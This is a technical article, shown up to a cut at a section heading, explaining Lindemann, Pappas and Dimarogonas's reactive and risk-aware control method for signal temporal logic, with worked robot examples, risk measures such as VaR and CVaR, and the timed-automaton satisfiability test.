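# Lars Lindemann's reactive and risk-aware control for signal temporal logic

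## Timed tasks for robots in uncertain surroundings

Reactive and risk-aware control for signal temporal logic is a method for making a robot carry out tasks with deadlines when it has only estimates of where things are and cannot predict what the people and equipment around it will do. An engineer writes the task in a formal language. Before the robot moves, an algorithm checks whether the robot can respond to every permitted sequence of events. A planner and a feedback controller then turn the result into motion. Three control theorists, Lars Lindemann, George Pappas and Dimos Dimarogonas, developed the method.

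The method grew out of Lindemann's doctorate at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, supervised by Dimarogonas. The thesis, *Planning and Control of Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), already dealt with sensor failures and imperfectly known environments. After defending it in October 2020, Lindemann spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, where Pappas works. The three presented their first joint step, *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2020), at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control that December. It added measures of risk to signal temporal logic. The full method followed in a preprint, *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2021). In the acknowledgements,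 they thank Antoine Girard, the opponent at Lindemann's defence, for help with defining when a task is achievable. The journal version (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2022) appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, pages 5262 to 5277. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) is among the recent papers that cite it. Lindemann was an assistant professor at the University of Southern California by the time of a 2024 seminar, *Safe Control for Learning-Enabled Autonomy with Conformal Prediction*, and is now an assistant professor at ETH Zurich's Automatic Control Laboratory, according to the ScholarLink profile *Dr. Lars Lindemann*.

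### Signal temporal logic

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how things change over time. Linear temporal logic, which is common in robotics, can express order and repetition (go to A, then to B, and keep coming back to A) but not duration. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express all three. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004 for monitoring, which means checking whether a signal meets a requirement. Control engineers use STL to write a formula for what the robot must do, called the specification, and then look for control inputs that make the robot's trajectory satisfy it.

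The smallest part of a signal temporal logic formula is the predicate, a condition on the robot's state $x$ at one moment. A predicate function $h$ turns the state into a real number, and the predicate holds when that number is at least 0. For example, $h(x) = \lVert x - D \rVert - 1$ requires the robot to be at least 1 metre from an object at point $D$. Predicates can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and three temporal operators specify when they must hold.

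"Always", written $G_{[a,b]}$, requires a condition to hold at every moment from $a$ to $b$ time units from now. With the predicate above and an interval from 5 to 25 seconds, the robot must keep its distance from $D$ throughout, and coming too close only at second 12 still makes the formula false. "Eventually", $F_{[a,b]}$, requires the condition to hold at at least one moment in the interval. A robot that must eventually reach a charging station within 5 seconds satisfies the formula by touching the station at second 4, even if it then drives away. "Until", $U_{[a,b]}$, combines two conditions. For example, a robot may have to keep its gripper closed until it gets to the table, and get there within 10 seconds. If it never arrives, it fails even if it keeps the gripper closed forever.

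Temporal operators can be nested. For example, "always, eventually within 60 seconds, be in region A" describes a patrol in which the next visit to A is never more than a minute away. "Until" is the only temporal operator required, since "eventually $\varphi$" is the same as "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never occurs.

The 2021 paper's version of the language is called reactive risk signal interval temporal logic (ReRiSITL). Its time intervals can be infinitely long but can't be single points, so a task can require arrival between 4 and 5 seconds from now but not at exactly 5. The language also has past-time versions of its temporal operators. For example, the past form of "eventually", written $\underline{F}$, holds if something was true at some moment in a given interval of the past.

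### Robustness

A trajectory either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, and engineers often want to know by how much. STL also assigns each formula a number, called its robustness, that measures this. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control With Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) gives the rules for computing robustness when signals are sampled in discrete steps, and the same rules carry over to continuous time.

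| Formula | Holds at time $t$ when | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| predicate $h(x) \ge 0$ | $h(x(t)) \ge 0$ | $h(x(t))$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ fails at $t$ | minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | both hold at $t$ | the smaller of the two values |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the smallest value of $\varphi$ in that interval |
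| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the largest value of $\varphi$ in that interval |
| $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi$ holds until then | for each candidate moment, the smaller of $\psi$ there and the lowest $\varphi$ before it; then the largest of these |

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from $D$ for three seconds and, in the same three seconds, come within half a metre of a charger. Its closest approach to $D$ is 1.4 metres, so the "always" part has robustness 0.4. Its closest approach to the charger is 0.3 metres, so the "eventually" part has robustness 0.2. The robustness of the whole task is the smaller value, 0.2. Any path that stays less than 20 centimetres from this one at every moment also completes the task.

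A positive value means that the formula holds and a negative value that it fails, but a value of exactly 0 does not in general determine which. The value depends on how the engineer wrote the predicate functions. With plain distances, as in this example, it is a margin in metres. With squared distances, which the 2021 paper uses, the sign means the same but the size is no longer a margin in metres. Robustness is useful for control because an optimizer can try to increase it. Farahani and colleagues, for example, choose inputs that keep its expected value high while limiting the control effort.

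### One robot, two regions, two obstacles

Lindemann and colleagues carry a single task through every stage of their method. A robot moves on a plane with two target regions, R1 around the point (8, 8) and R2 around (2, 4), and two obstacles, O1 around (5, 7) and O2 around (5, 5). The robot must reach R1 within 5 time units. It must avoid both obstacles at all times. And if a person has called for help within the last time unit, it must reach R2 within 3. As a formula:

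$$\phi = F_{(0,5)}\,\mu_{R1} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,\infty)}\Big(\mu_{O1} \wedge \mu_{O2} \wedge \big(\underline{F}_{(0,1)}\,\mu^{uc} \Rightarrow F_{(0,3)}\,\mu_{R2}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\Rightarrow$ means "if … then", and each $\mu$ is a condition that is true or false at a given moment. The conditions $\mu_{R1}$ and $\mu_{R2}$ stand for being in a region, $\mu_{O1}$ and $\mu_{O2}$ for being clear of an obstacle, and $\mu^{uc}$ for the call. Round brackets mean that an interval excludes its endpoints. The outer "always" has no end time, so the robot must respond whenever the call comes.

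The formula is slightly stricter than its English paraphrase. If the call comes at time 10, "a call within the last time unit" stays true until time 11, and at each of those moments a visit to R2 must still lie ahead. A robot that reaches R2 at 10.5 and leaves at once has therefore not satisfied the formula. One visit between times 11 and 13 is enough.

All four places are discs. The robot is inside R1 when it is within about 0.71 of the centre (a squared distance of at most 0.5), and the obstacles are the same size. The robot does not know the centres exactly. Each centre coordinate follows a normal distribution around the value given above, with a variance of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32.

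The straight line from R1 to R2 passes through (5, 6), the midpoint between the two obstacles. If the centres lay exactly at their means, a robot on that line would clear each disc by about 0.12, which is less than half the typical error in one coordinate. A robot that takes this line, the shortest route for answering a call after visiting R1, could therefore hit an obstacle. A controller that treated the estimated positions as exact would not rule out this route.

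### Where things are and what will happen

The example contains two kinds of uncertainty, which the method handles differently. The first is in the positions of the regions and obstacles, which are random but have a known distribution. This is a fair model of mapping software, since a robot that builds a map as it moves can estimate a mean and a variance for the position of each object it detects. An engineer can use the distribution to calculate the probability that a robot at a given spot is inside R1, and can decide how much risk to accept. The paper includes this decision in the formula by making each $\mu$ for a region or an obstacle a risk predicate, which is true when a chosen measure of risk stays below a threshold. For the regions, this means that the robot must be inside with a probability of at least 0.8.

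Lindemann and colleagues treat the call for help as an uncontrollable proposition, an event that the environment switches on and off through some unknown process. They treat sensor failures and lost communication the same way. Because the probability distribution of calls is unknown, the robot cannot average over them and needs a strategy that works for every permitted sequence. The strategy must also be nonanticipative, meaning that what the robot does at any time may depend only on the events it has seen by then. The robot may therefore accept a 20 per cent chance of missing R1 because its map is wrong, but it may not ignore a fifth of the calls on the same grounds.

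The robot knows its own position exactly, and the objects do not move. The paper draws the objects' positions from one fixed distribution. It notes that they could instead vary randomly over time, but leaves this extension out to avoid further technical complexity.

### Earlier methods and the gap

Before 2020, most methods for controlling a robot under an STL specification assumed a known environment. Many translated the specification into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and re-solved it as the robot moved.

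Sadigh and Kapoor's *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) brought probability into the predicates. They noted that robots learn many of their safety conditions from sensor data, through classifiers that are sometimes wrong. A Bayesian classifier returns a distribution instead of a single guess, and Sadigh and Kapoor put that distribution into the formula as a chance constraint, so that a predicate holds if the underlying condition is true with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. As the robot gathers data, the distribution changes, and the predicate changes with it. They worked out the control problem for Gaussian uncertainty and tested it on simulated quadrotors and autonomous cars. Chance constraints for STL were so new that *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015), which appeared in the same month with a different logic of the same name, reported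 that no probabilistic form of STL existed.

Farahani and colleagues instead model randomness in the motion of the system. Their controller steers a linear system subject to random disturbances at every time step, and it replans after each step over the remaining time. It needs only the range of the disturbances and bounds on their mean, not their exact distribution. They tested it on the heating and ventilation of a building. Their probability bound applies to the entire run, whereas Sadigh and Kapoor bound the probability of each predicate at each moment, and small risks at many moments can add up to a considerable one. Lindemann and colleagues later followed Sadigh and Kapoor in keeping the probabilities inside the predicates.

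Neither approach dealt with a call for help. *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2015), by Raman, Donzé, Sadigh and colleagues, came closest by treating the environment as an adversary. Their algorithm finds a control sequence that satisfies the formula against the environment behaviours collected so far, searches for a behaviour that defeats this sequence, adds it to the collection and tries again. Lindemann and colleagues object that the method ignores spatial risk, accepts only bounded specifications, and does not let the specification depend explicitly on the environment, though Raman and colleagues also show how to repeat the procedure over a moving time window to fulfil requirements with no end date. Their model advances in discrete steps, while the 2021 paper works in continuous time. D. Gundana and Hadas Kress-Gazit had also added events to STL in 2020,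 but according to Lindemann and colleagues they tested their strategy only empirically and gave no formal guarantee.

Risk measures that go beyond a bare probability entered STL in 2020, through the conference paper by Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas and a parallel one by Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Neither paper considered uncontrollable events. The 2021 paper claims to fill a gap by combining responses to events, treatment of risk and a proof of correctness in one planning and control framework. Its survey of the literature supports that claim well. Its broader claim, that nobody had rigorously addressed reactive planning under STL, is harder to reconcile with the work of Raman and colleagues, who had tackled adversarial environments six years earlier.

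## Bounding the risk of violating a spatial requirement

The risk predicates in the running example come from the 2020 conference paper, in which Lindemann and colleagues extended STL to risk signal temporal logic (RiSTL). RiSTL differs from STL only in its predicates, and ReRiSITL uses the same risk predicates. Each limits the risk of violating a requirement $h(x, X) \ge 0$, where $x$ is the robot's position and $X$ is the objects' random positions.

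### Three measures of risk

The number $-h(x, X)$ serves as a loss. It is positive when the robot violates the requirement, and it grows with the size of the violation. A risk measure $R$ turns this random loss into one number, and the risk predicate holds when

$$R(-h(x, X)) \le \gamma .$$

The engineer chooses the measure and the threshold $\gamma$. Lindemann and colleagues work with three measures, although their definition admits others.

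The simplest risk measure is the expected value, the average loss over all possible positions of the objects. It is neutral towards risk, so a comfortable margin in most cases can offset a collision in the rest.

The Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level $\beta$ is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(-h) = \min\{d : P(-h \le d) \ge \beta\}.$$

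With $\gamma = 0$, a VaR predicate holds exactly when $P(h \ge 0) \ge \beta$, so it is a chance constraint of the kind Sadigh and Kapoor had already added to STL.

The Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst $1-\beta$ share of outcomes, so it also depends on how bad those outcomes are. Suppose a robot clears an obstacle by 1 metre with probability 0.95 and otherwise cuts 10 centimetres into it. The VaR at level 0.9 is −1, and it would still be −1 if the robot cut 2 metres into the obstacle. The CVaR averages over the worst tenth of cases, half of which are collisions and half clear passes. It is −0.45 for the shallow cut and 0.5 for the deep one, so only the shallow case satisfies a CVaR predicate with $\gamma = 0$.

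Both papers by Lindemann and colleagues write CVaR as $E[-h \mid -h > \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(-h)]$. This is correct for smooth distributions but not for a loss with only two possible values, as here. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula, which covers both cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(-h) = \inf_{b}\Big\{\, b + \tfrac{1}{1-\beta}\, E\big[\max(-h-b,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

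A more formal objection to VaR, given in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, is that the VaR of the sum of two losses can exceed the sum of their VaRs. For example, if two independent hazards each cause a loss of 1 with probability 0.08, the VaR of each at level 0.9 is 0, but the VaR of their total is 1. CVaR does not have this defect. The defect matters less in temporal logic than in finance, however, because STL combines predicates through maxima and minima rather than adding losses.

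### Two paths between two obstacles

To show that the choice matters, the 2020 paper compares two paths, red and blue, past a pair of obstacles whose mean centres are (0.75, 2) and (−0.75, 2). The robot must reach a goal region around (0, 4) within 6 time units and avoid both obstacles throughout. Of the two, only the red path reaches the centre of the goal. Lindemann and colleagues score both paths by robustness, once with chance predicates (at least 0.5 probability) and once with CVaR predicates ($\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 1.5$).

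When every coordinate has a variance of 0.75, the red path scores better under both the chance and the CVaR predicates. When the variance of the obstacles is doubled and that of the goal stays the same, the red path still scores better under the chance predicates, but the blue path scores better under the CVaR predicates, because avoiding the obstacles has become more important relative to reaching the middle of the goal.

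This example does not isolate the effect of averaging over the tail. The chance and CVaR formulas use different levels, and their predicates measure robustness differently, as a difference between probabilities for chance and between distances for CVaR. The losses are also normal, because the positions are normal and the predicates linear, so the CVaR at level 0.8 equals the VaR at a level of about 0.92. Using VaR at that stricter level would therefore have given exactly the same ranking. CVaR adds more when the distribution is lopsided or has several peaks, such as when an obstacle may be in one of two places.

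### Replacing a risk predicate by an ordinary one

Existing controllers for STL need predicates without random quantities. Lindemann and colleagues therefore replace each risk predicate by an ordinary predicate evaluated at the mean $\tilde\mu$ of the objects' positions, a step they call determinization:

$$h(x, \tilde\mu) \ge c .$$

The constant $c$ is a safety margin. It must be large enough that every point in the tightened region, where this condition holds, also satisfies the risk predicate. If $c$ is too large, the tightened region is empty and the robot cannot satisfy the condition.

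The 2020 paper illustrates this on a line. The robot at $x$ must stay below a random point $X$ that follows a standard normal distribution, so $h = X - x$. Since the mean of $X$ is 0, the tightened condition is $x \le -c$. For $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0$, the three measures need these margins:

| Measure | Risk at position $x$ | Smallest $c$ | Probability that $h \ge 0$ at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
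| Expected value | $x$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| VaR | $x + 0.842$ | 0.842 | 0.80 |
| CVaR | $x + 1.400$ | 1.400 | 0.92 |

In this example the tightened region equals the risk-bounded one, so determinization rules out no acceptable position. The same is true whenever $h$ is linear in the robot's position, meaning $h(x, X) = v^T x + h'(X)$ for some fixed vector $v$. Moving the robot then shifts the distribution of the loss without changing its shape. The risk predicate and the tightened predicate both describe half-spaces with parallel boundaries, and the choice

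$$c = h'(\tilde\mu) + R(-h'(X)) - \gamma$$

makes the boundaries coincide. To check some other value of $c$, the engineer need only evaluate the risk at one worst point of the tightened region. For a nonlinear $h$ the two boundaries may have different shapes, in which case any safe $c$ excludes some acceptable positions, and checking it is in general a nonconvex problem.

In the soundness theorem of the 2021 paper, Lindemann and colleagues prove that a trajectory that satisfies the tightened formula also satisfies the original risk formula, provided that every tightened region lies inside its risk-bounded region, the robot stays in the workspace and the formula contains no negated risk predicates. The proof works up from the predicates. Whenever a tightened predicate is true, so is the risk predicate that it replaced. Both formulas combine their predicates with the same "and", "or" and temporal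 operators, and none of these can turn false because one of its parts turned true.

If a formula contains negations, satisfying its tightened version may not satisfy the original risk formula. For example, a robot just outside the tightened region but still inside the risk-bounded one satisfies the negated tightened predicate but not the negated risk predicate. One can fix this by treating the negated risk predicate, $R(-h) > \gamma$, as a separate predicate and replacing it with $h(x, \tilde\mu) \le c$, where $c$ is small enough for the replacement to imply the original. The running example doesn't need this change because the only negation implied by its "if … then" applies to the call for help rather than to a risk predicate.

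A negated risk predicate can be true even when the robot is probably inside the region. If "in R1" requires a probability of at least 0.8, "not in R1" is true for a robot that is inside with probability 0.79. To keep the robot out of a region, the engineer has to reverse the sign of $h$ and bound the risk of being inside, as the obstacle predicates do.

### The tightened map

In the running example, the two target regions use VaR at level 0.8 and the two obstacles CVaR at level 0.9, all with $\gamma = 0$. The predicate functions are

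$$h_R = 0.5 - \lVert x - X_R \rVert^2, \qquad h_O = \lVert x - X_O \rVert^2 - 0.5 .$$

Lindemann and colleagues set $c = 0.35$ for the target regions and $c = 0.9$ for the obstacles. Tightening reduces the radius of each target region from 0.71 to 0.39 and increases the radius of each obstacle from 0.71 to 1.18. The obstacles, which were 0.59 apart at their mean positions, now overlap, so the robot can no longer pass between them. At the midpoint of the original gap, the probability of each obstacle covering the robot would have been about 0.13.

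Determinization can be exact here even though the squared distances in $h$ are not linear. Each object's two coordinates have the same variance, so the risk depends only on the robot's distance from the object's mean centre, and the risk-bounded regions are discs too.

However, the published constants are slightly too small. For a robot at the edge of the tightened R1, the squared distance to the true centre, divided by the variance of 0.1, follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.5. A calculation from the preprint's numbers then gives a probability of about 0.755 that the robot is inside R1, below the required 0.8. Raising $c$ to about 0.39 would give 0.8 and shrink the radius to 0.33. The constant for the obstacle is also slightly too small. At the edge, the CVaR is about 0.015 when it should be at most 0, and a $c$ of about 0.93 would correct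 this. Both errors are small and easy to fix, but the theorem assumes that the tightened regions lie inside the risk-bounded ones. With the preprint's constants they do not, so the theorem does not cover the example as printed.

The same distribution limits the probability that the engineer can require. Even at the mean centre of R1, a robot is inside the true region with a probability of only about 0.92, so no position could meet a requirement of 0.95. For the obstacles, a CVaR of 0 still allows a collision probability of about 4 per cent. The expected value would be a poor choice here because randomness adds 0.2 to the average squared distance. A robot could therefore satisfy an expected-value predicate while only 0.55 from the mean centre of an obstacle whose radius is 0.71.

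### Risk at each moment and risk over the whole task

The main limitation of risk predicates is that they bound the risk separately at each moment. Lindemann and colleagues noted in 2020 that RiSTL can require the risk of hitting an obstacle to be small at every moment, but it cannot bound the risk of ever hitting it.

The risk of a collision can be low at every moment even when a collision at some point in the run is certain. Suppose an obstacle stands still in one of ten cells, each equally likely, and the robot visits all ten. At each moment the risk of a collision is 10 per cent, so the robot satisfies "always clear with probability at least 0.9", yet it is certain to hit the obstacle. CVaR has the same problem. Suppose there are 20 cells, the robot visits them all, and $h$ is 1 in a free cell and −1 in the occupied one. At any moment, the worst tenth of outcomes is half collisions and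 half clear passes. The CVaR at level 0.9 is therefore 0, which meets the requirement at $\gamma = 0$, although the robot is again certain to collide.

Suppose a robot circles a lone obstacle once, along the edge of the tightened disc, and the obstacle has the size and uncertainty of O1 in the running example. The probability of a collision is below 5 per cent at each moment but about 32 per cent over the full circle, because an obstacle that is off-centre by more than 0.48 in any direction will block the path somewhere.

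This gap affects "always", and therefore the safety part of the task. It does not affect "eventually", because if the robot is inside R1 with probability 0.8 at one moment, the probability that it is ever inside R1 is at least 0.8.

Lindemann and colleagues argue that bounding the risk at each moment makes the problem tractable, because it lets them convert a random control problem into a deterministic one. The argument has some merit, since the robot moves in continuous time. In discrete time, an engineer could divide a total allowance of 10 per cent among 100 steps and permit 0.1 per cent at each. Continuous time has infinitely many moments, so dividing the allowance equally would permit no risk at any of them. Even so, the resulting guarantee is weaker than a bound on the total risk. In the 2021 paper the objects stay where they are for the whole run, as in the ten-cell example.

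A parallel line of work computes a risk for the entire formula but does not close the gap. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* defines the risk of violating "A and B" as the larger of the two individual risks, the risk of violating "A or B" as the smaller, and the risk of violating "always A" as the largest risk of violating A at any one time. In the ten-cell example, this gives 10 per cent for the whole run. The recursion makes the problem tractable because a bound on the formula's risk reduces to bounds on the risks of individual predicates.

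That paper also drops the assumption of a known distribution. Here the randomness is in the robot's motion, and the controller uses the worst VaR over all distributions with a given mean and variance. For linear predicates, a permitted risk of 10 per cent requires a margin of 3 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 for a normal distribution. In the *Control Design* simulations, two robots had to avoid a square obstacle, and one of them had to reach a goal. When the controller ignored the disturbances, 16 of 100 runs reached the goal and some hit the obstacle. With the margins, 98 of 100 reached the goal. The margins stopped growing after one second to keep the problem manageable, so the runs show that the margins help but do not test the theoretical bound exactly.

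*Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to continuous time and to tasks with no end time. The method first sets a feedback gain, which determines how the robot's uncertainty evolves, and then steers the robot's mean position through regions that shrink as the uncertainty grows. It is sound but not complete, so it may miss a solution that exists. Here too, the risk predicates apply to each moment separately.

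### The risk of a whole run

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, closed the gap by changing the order of the two steps. They first compute the robustness of the whole formula for each possible run, then apply a risk measure to the distribution of these values to get the STL robustness risk. In the ten-cell example with $h = \pm 1$, every run contains a collision and has robustness −1, so the VaR of the loss is 1 at every level and the robot fails.

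The exact distance between a run and the nearest violating run is hard to compute, so Lindemann and his coauthors use the standard robustness rules, which never overstate that distance. The resulting risk is an upper bound on the true risk for any risk measure that never rates a larger loss as less risky, including VaR and CVaR. They estimate this bound from sampled runs, and for VaR the estimate is itself an upper bound with high probability.

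Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method to continuous time and CVaR. They tested it on four neural networks that keep a car in its lane in the driving simulator CARLA, measuring the car's distance from its intended path and its heading error on a double left turn. They used simulated runs to estimate each controller's risk under five specifications and identify the least risky controller. The estimate requires no particular form of distribution.

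This answers the objection for checking a controller, but not for designing one. An engineer could plan with tightened predicates, draw thousands of possible maps and count how often the planned path fails. In the reactive setting, this check works for only one sequence of calls at a time, because nobody knows the probability distribution of the calls.

A single risk figure for the whole formula also doesn't show which requirement is at risk. Wongpiromsarn objects that temporal logic methods combine all requirements into one formula, even though avoiding a collision matters more than using the indicator correctly. The alternative is a rulebook in which each rule has its own violation measure, risk measure, threshold and priority. This approach also accounts for how the robot's path changes the behaviour of others, as when a slowing car encourages a pedestrian to cross.

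### Looking before passing

All these methods take the uncertainty as given or let it evolve independently of where the robot goes, but a robot can often reduce it by moving to where its sensors work better. Han, Verhagen and colleagues built this effect into RiSTL in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (October 2026). Their planner represents the robot's belief about its position as a normal distribution, and chooses the path and the resulting uncertainty together.

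The usual description of the belief, by mean and covariance, makes the optimization nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck in a poor solution. Han and colleagues use the inverse of the covariance instead, which turns VaR predicates with a permitted risk below one half into convex constraints. They also relax the rule for updating the belief and prove that this does not change which control inputs are feasible or optimal. Their planner is sound and complete for a model with discrete time steps, linear motion and regions with straight sides.

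In one simulation, the robot was initially too uncertain of its position to drive through a narrow gap between two obstacles. It detoured to a light, where its position measurements were more accurate, and then drove through the gap. It continued to the farther and smaller of two goals because that one was also lit. The planner found its first valid plan in 2.1 seconds and its best, with a robustness of 0.146, in 83 seconds. A gradient-based planner with eight starting points took 170 seconds and reached 0.129. In a second task, where the robot had to move slowly until it was sure of its position, the new planner needed 5.6 seconds and the gradient-based one found no valid plan.

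The running example has the same kind of gap, and there the 2021 method can only send the robot round. The planner still has the limit on "always", because its risk predicates apply to each time step separately. They also apply to each edge of a region separately, so to be inside a square, the robot must be on the right side of each of the four edges with the required probability. If each edge carries a 5 per cent risk, the probability of being outside the square can approach 20 per cent. Han and colleagues also assume that future measurements will match the predicted ones, so the simulated plans do not show how the robot would cope with an unexpected one.

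## Deciding in advance whether every event can be answered

Risk predicates describe where things are, so they don't cover the call for help. Lindemann and colleagues treat the call as an uncontrollable proposition, a true-or-false signal $s(t)$ that the robot observes only at time $t$. Before planning any motion, they check whether the robot could fulfil the task for every permitted signal.

### One strategy for all signals

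A strategy assigns a trajectory to each event signal. It is nonanticipative if any two signals that agree up to time $t$ lead to trajectories that also agree up to time $t$.

The preprint calls a task satisfiable if for every event signal there exists a nonanticipative strategy that fulfils the formula. Read literally, this permits a different strategy for each signal. Nonanticipativity then has no effect, because the strategy can be a fixed trajectory that suits the known signal and that the robot follows whatever happens. Suppose a robot must be at the left door at time 5 if a call comes at time 10, and at the right door at time 5 if no call comes. "Always go left" works for one signal and "always go right" for the other, so the task is satisfiable under the literal reading. But no robot can carry it out, because at time 5 it does not know whether the call will come.

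The definition should require one nonanticipative strategy that works for every signal. The algorithm does check this stronger condition, because it builds the strategy move by move, and each move depends only on the state reached so far and the current event.

### From a formula to a finite automaton

The algorithm first replaces every risk predicate and uncontrollable proposition with a symbol that is either true or false. This gives a formula in metric interval temporal logic, which has the same timed operators but doesn't describe geometry. Ferrère, Maler and colleagues had already shown how to build a timed signal transducer, an automaton with clocks, for formulas in this language. Its states and transitions carry conditions on the input, such as "in R1 and no call". All clocks run at the same speed, and a transition can reset a clock to zero. Conditions on the clocks limit how long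 the automaton may stay in a state and when it may take a transition.

The construction rewrites the formula using only four temporal operators: "until" without a deadline, "eventually" with a deadline, and the past forms of both. Each operator has its own small transducer. The construction connects these transducers according to the formula's structure, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The output of the complete transducer at time 0 is the truth value of the whole formula.

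When an "until" has no deadline, a robot that must keep its gripper closed until it reaches the table could keep it closed forever and never reach the table, without breaking a rule at any particular moment. To exclude such runs, the transducer has accepting states, and a valid run must return to them infinitely often (a Büchi condition).

Replacing predicates with symbols discards the geometry, so the transducer may contain a state that requires the robot to be in R1 and R2 at once, although their centres are about 7 units apart. If no combination of position and event can satisfy the condition on a state or transition, the algorithm deletes it. Each check is an optimization problem, which is easier to solve after determinization. Each check covers a single moment and does not account for how fast the robot can drive.

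The clocks can still take infinitely many values. Rajeev Alur and David Dill's theory of timed automata solves this by grouping clock values into regions that allow the same future behaviour. With one clock and conditions that use no number above 3, eight regions are enough: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, and so on, up to exactly 3 and then above 3. With several clocks, a region also records which clock will reach a whole number next. Each state of the resulting finite automaton combines a transducer state with a clock region. At each step, the automaton either takes a transition or lets time pass into the next region. Lindemann and colleagues keep these two kinds of step separate because a call can come in any region. The automaton can be very large, since the number of transducer states may grow exponentially with the complexity of the formula and the length of its time intervals.

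### The winning set

The winning set contains the states from which the robot can keep satisfying the specification whatever events occur. To compute it, Lindemann and colleagues adapt an algorithm that Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis published in 1995 for games between a controller and its environment. Its basic operation is the controllable predecessor. For a set of states $W$, the controllable predecessor $\pi(W)$ contains every state from which the robot can move into $W$ in one step, whatever the event:

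$$\pi(W) = \{\,q : \text{for every event } s \text{ some position } x \text{ allows a transition from } q \text{ into } W\,\}.$$

The algorithm uses this operation in two nested loops. It starts with all states as candidates, $W_0$. The inner loop starts from the accepting states that have a guaranteed move into the current candidates $W_i$, and works backwards, adding every state from which the robot can force a visit to one of them. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the accepting states and $H_0 = \emptyset$, each step computes

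$$H_{j+1} = \pi(H_j) \cup \big(\mathcal{A} \cap \pi(W_i)\big).$$

When $H$ stops growing, it becomes the new candidate set $W_{i+1}$, and the outer loop repeats until this set stops changing. The inner loop finds states from which the robot can force one visit to an accepting state, and the outer loop keeps only those from which it can force infinitely many such visits.

Consider a game with three states, of which only A is accepting. A always leads to B. B leads to A if no event occurs and to C if one does. C always leads to A. All three states have a guaranteed move to some candidate, so the inner loop starts with {A}. It then adds C, which always leads to A. It cannot add B in the same step, because an event at B would lead to C, which was not yet in the set. It adds B in the next step, since both A and C are now in the set. The winning set is {A, B, C}.

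Now suppose C leads to a dead end D instead. The inner loop again starts with {A}, but it cannot add C, which leads to D, or B, from which an event leads to C. Only A remains a candidate. The second round removes A because it leads only to B, which is no longer a candidate, so the winning set is empty. A single round would have kept A, because A is accepting and has a successor.

According to the theorem in the 2021 paper, the task is satisfiable if the initial state is in the winning set and some first transition has the output "true". The theorem states these as separate conditions, but whatever event occurs at time 0, a single transition must both have the output "true" and lead into the winning set. The transducer also accepts runs that violate the formula, and marks them "false". In the running example, a robot that goes straight to R2 and stays there never reaches R1, but its run is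 still accepted. The initial state could therefore be in the winning set even if the robot cannot fulfil the task.

### Momentary events with a known gap

The theorem also assumes that uncontrollable propositions are true only at isolated instants, with a known minimum gap $\zeta$ between events. The algorithm builds this gap into the automaton as a clock. The controllable predecessor must therefore cover every event that the gap still permits, but no others. Otherwise, the robot would lose in any state just after a call.

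Without a minimum gap between calls, the environment could call infinitely often within one second. The length of the gap can also determine whether the robot can fulfil its task. In the running example, it can with $\zeta = 5$ but not with $\zeta = 1$. The robot also needs events to be instantaneous so that it can replan. Each event is followed by a period without events, so the robot knows which conditions will hold just afterwards and can choose its next state accordingly.

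The robot, too, could win unfairly, by making infinitely many moves before a deadline so that the deadline never arrives. For example, if it has to reach R1 by time 5 and is too far away, it could change state at times 4, 4.5, 4.75 and so on. To exclude such moves, known as Zeno behaviour, Lindemann and colleagues require a small delay $\varepsilon$ between transitions. A robot that needs to make two moves in quicker succession then fails the test even if it could fulfil the task, so they call the test sufficient but not necessary.

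The delay that Lindemann and colleagues describe applies to every transition, which excludes more than necessary. An event forces a transition when it occurs, so if a call comes less than $\varepsilon$ after the robot's last move, the delay blocks that transition and the run ends. Limiting the delay to the robot's own moves would avoid this, since $\zeta$ already spaces out the events. The paper also mentions less invasive ways to exclude Zeno behaviour.

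The test can also reject a task because its formula refers to future events. For example, "either a call will come within the next minute or it will not" is always true, but the transducer has separate runs for the two cases. The robot has to choose one immediately, and the environment can then do the opposite. The running example avoids this problem because it refers only to past calls.

### Agents with goals of their own

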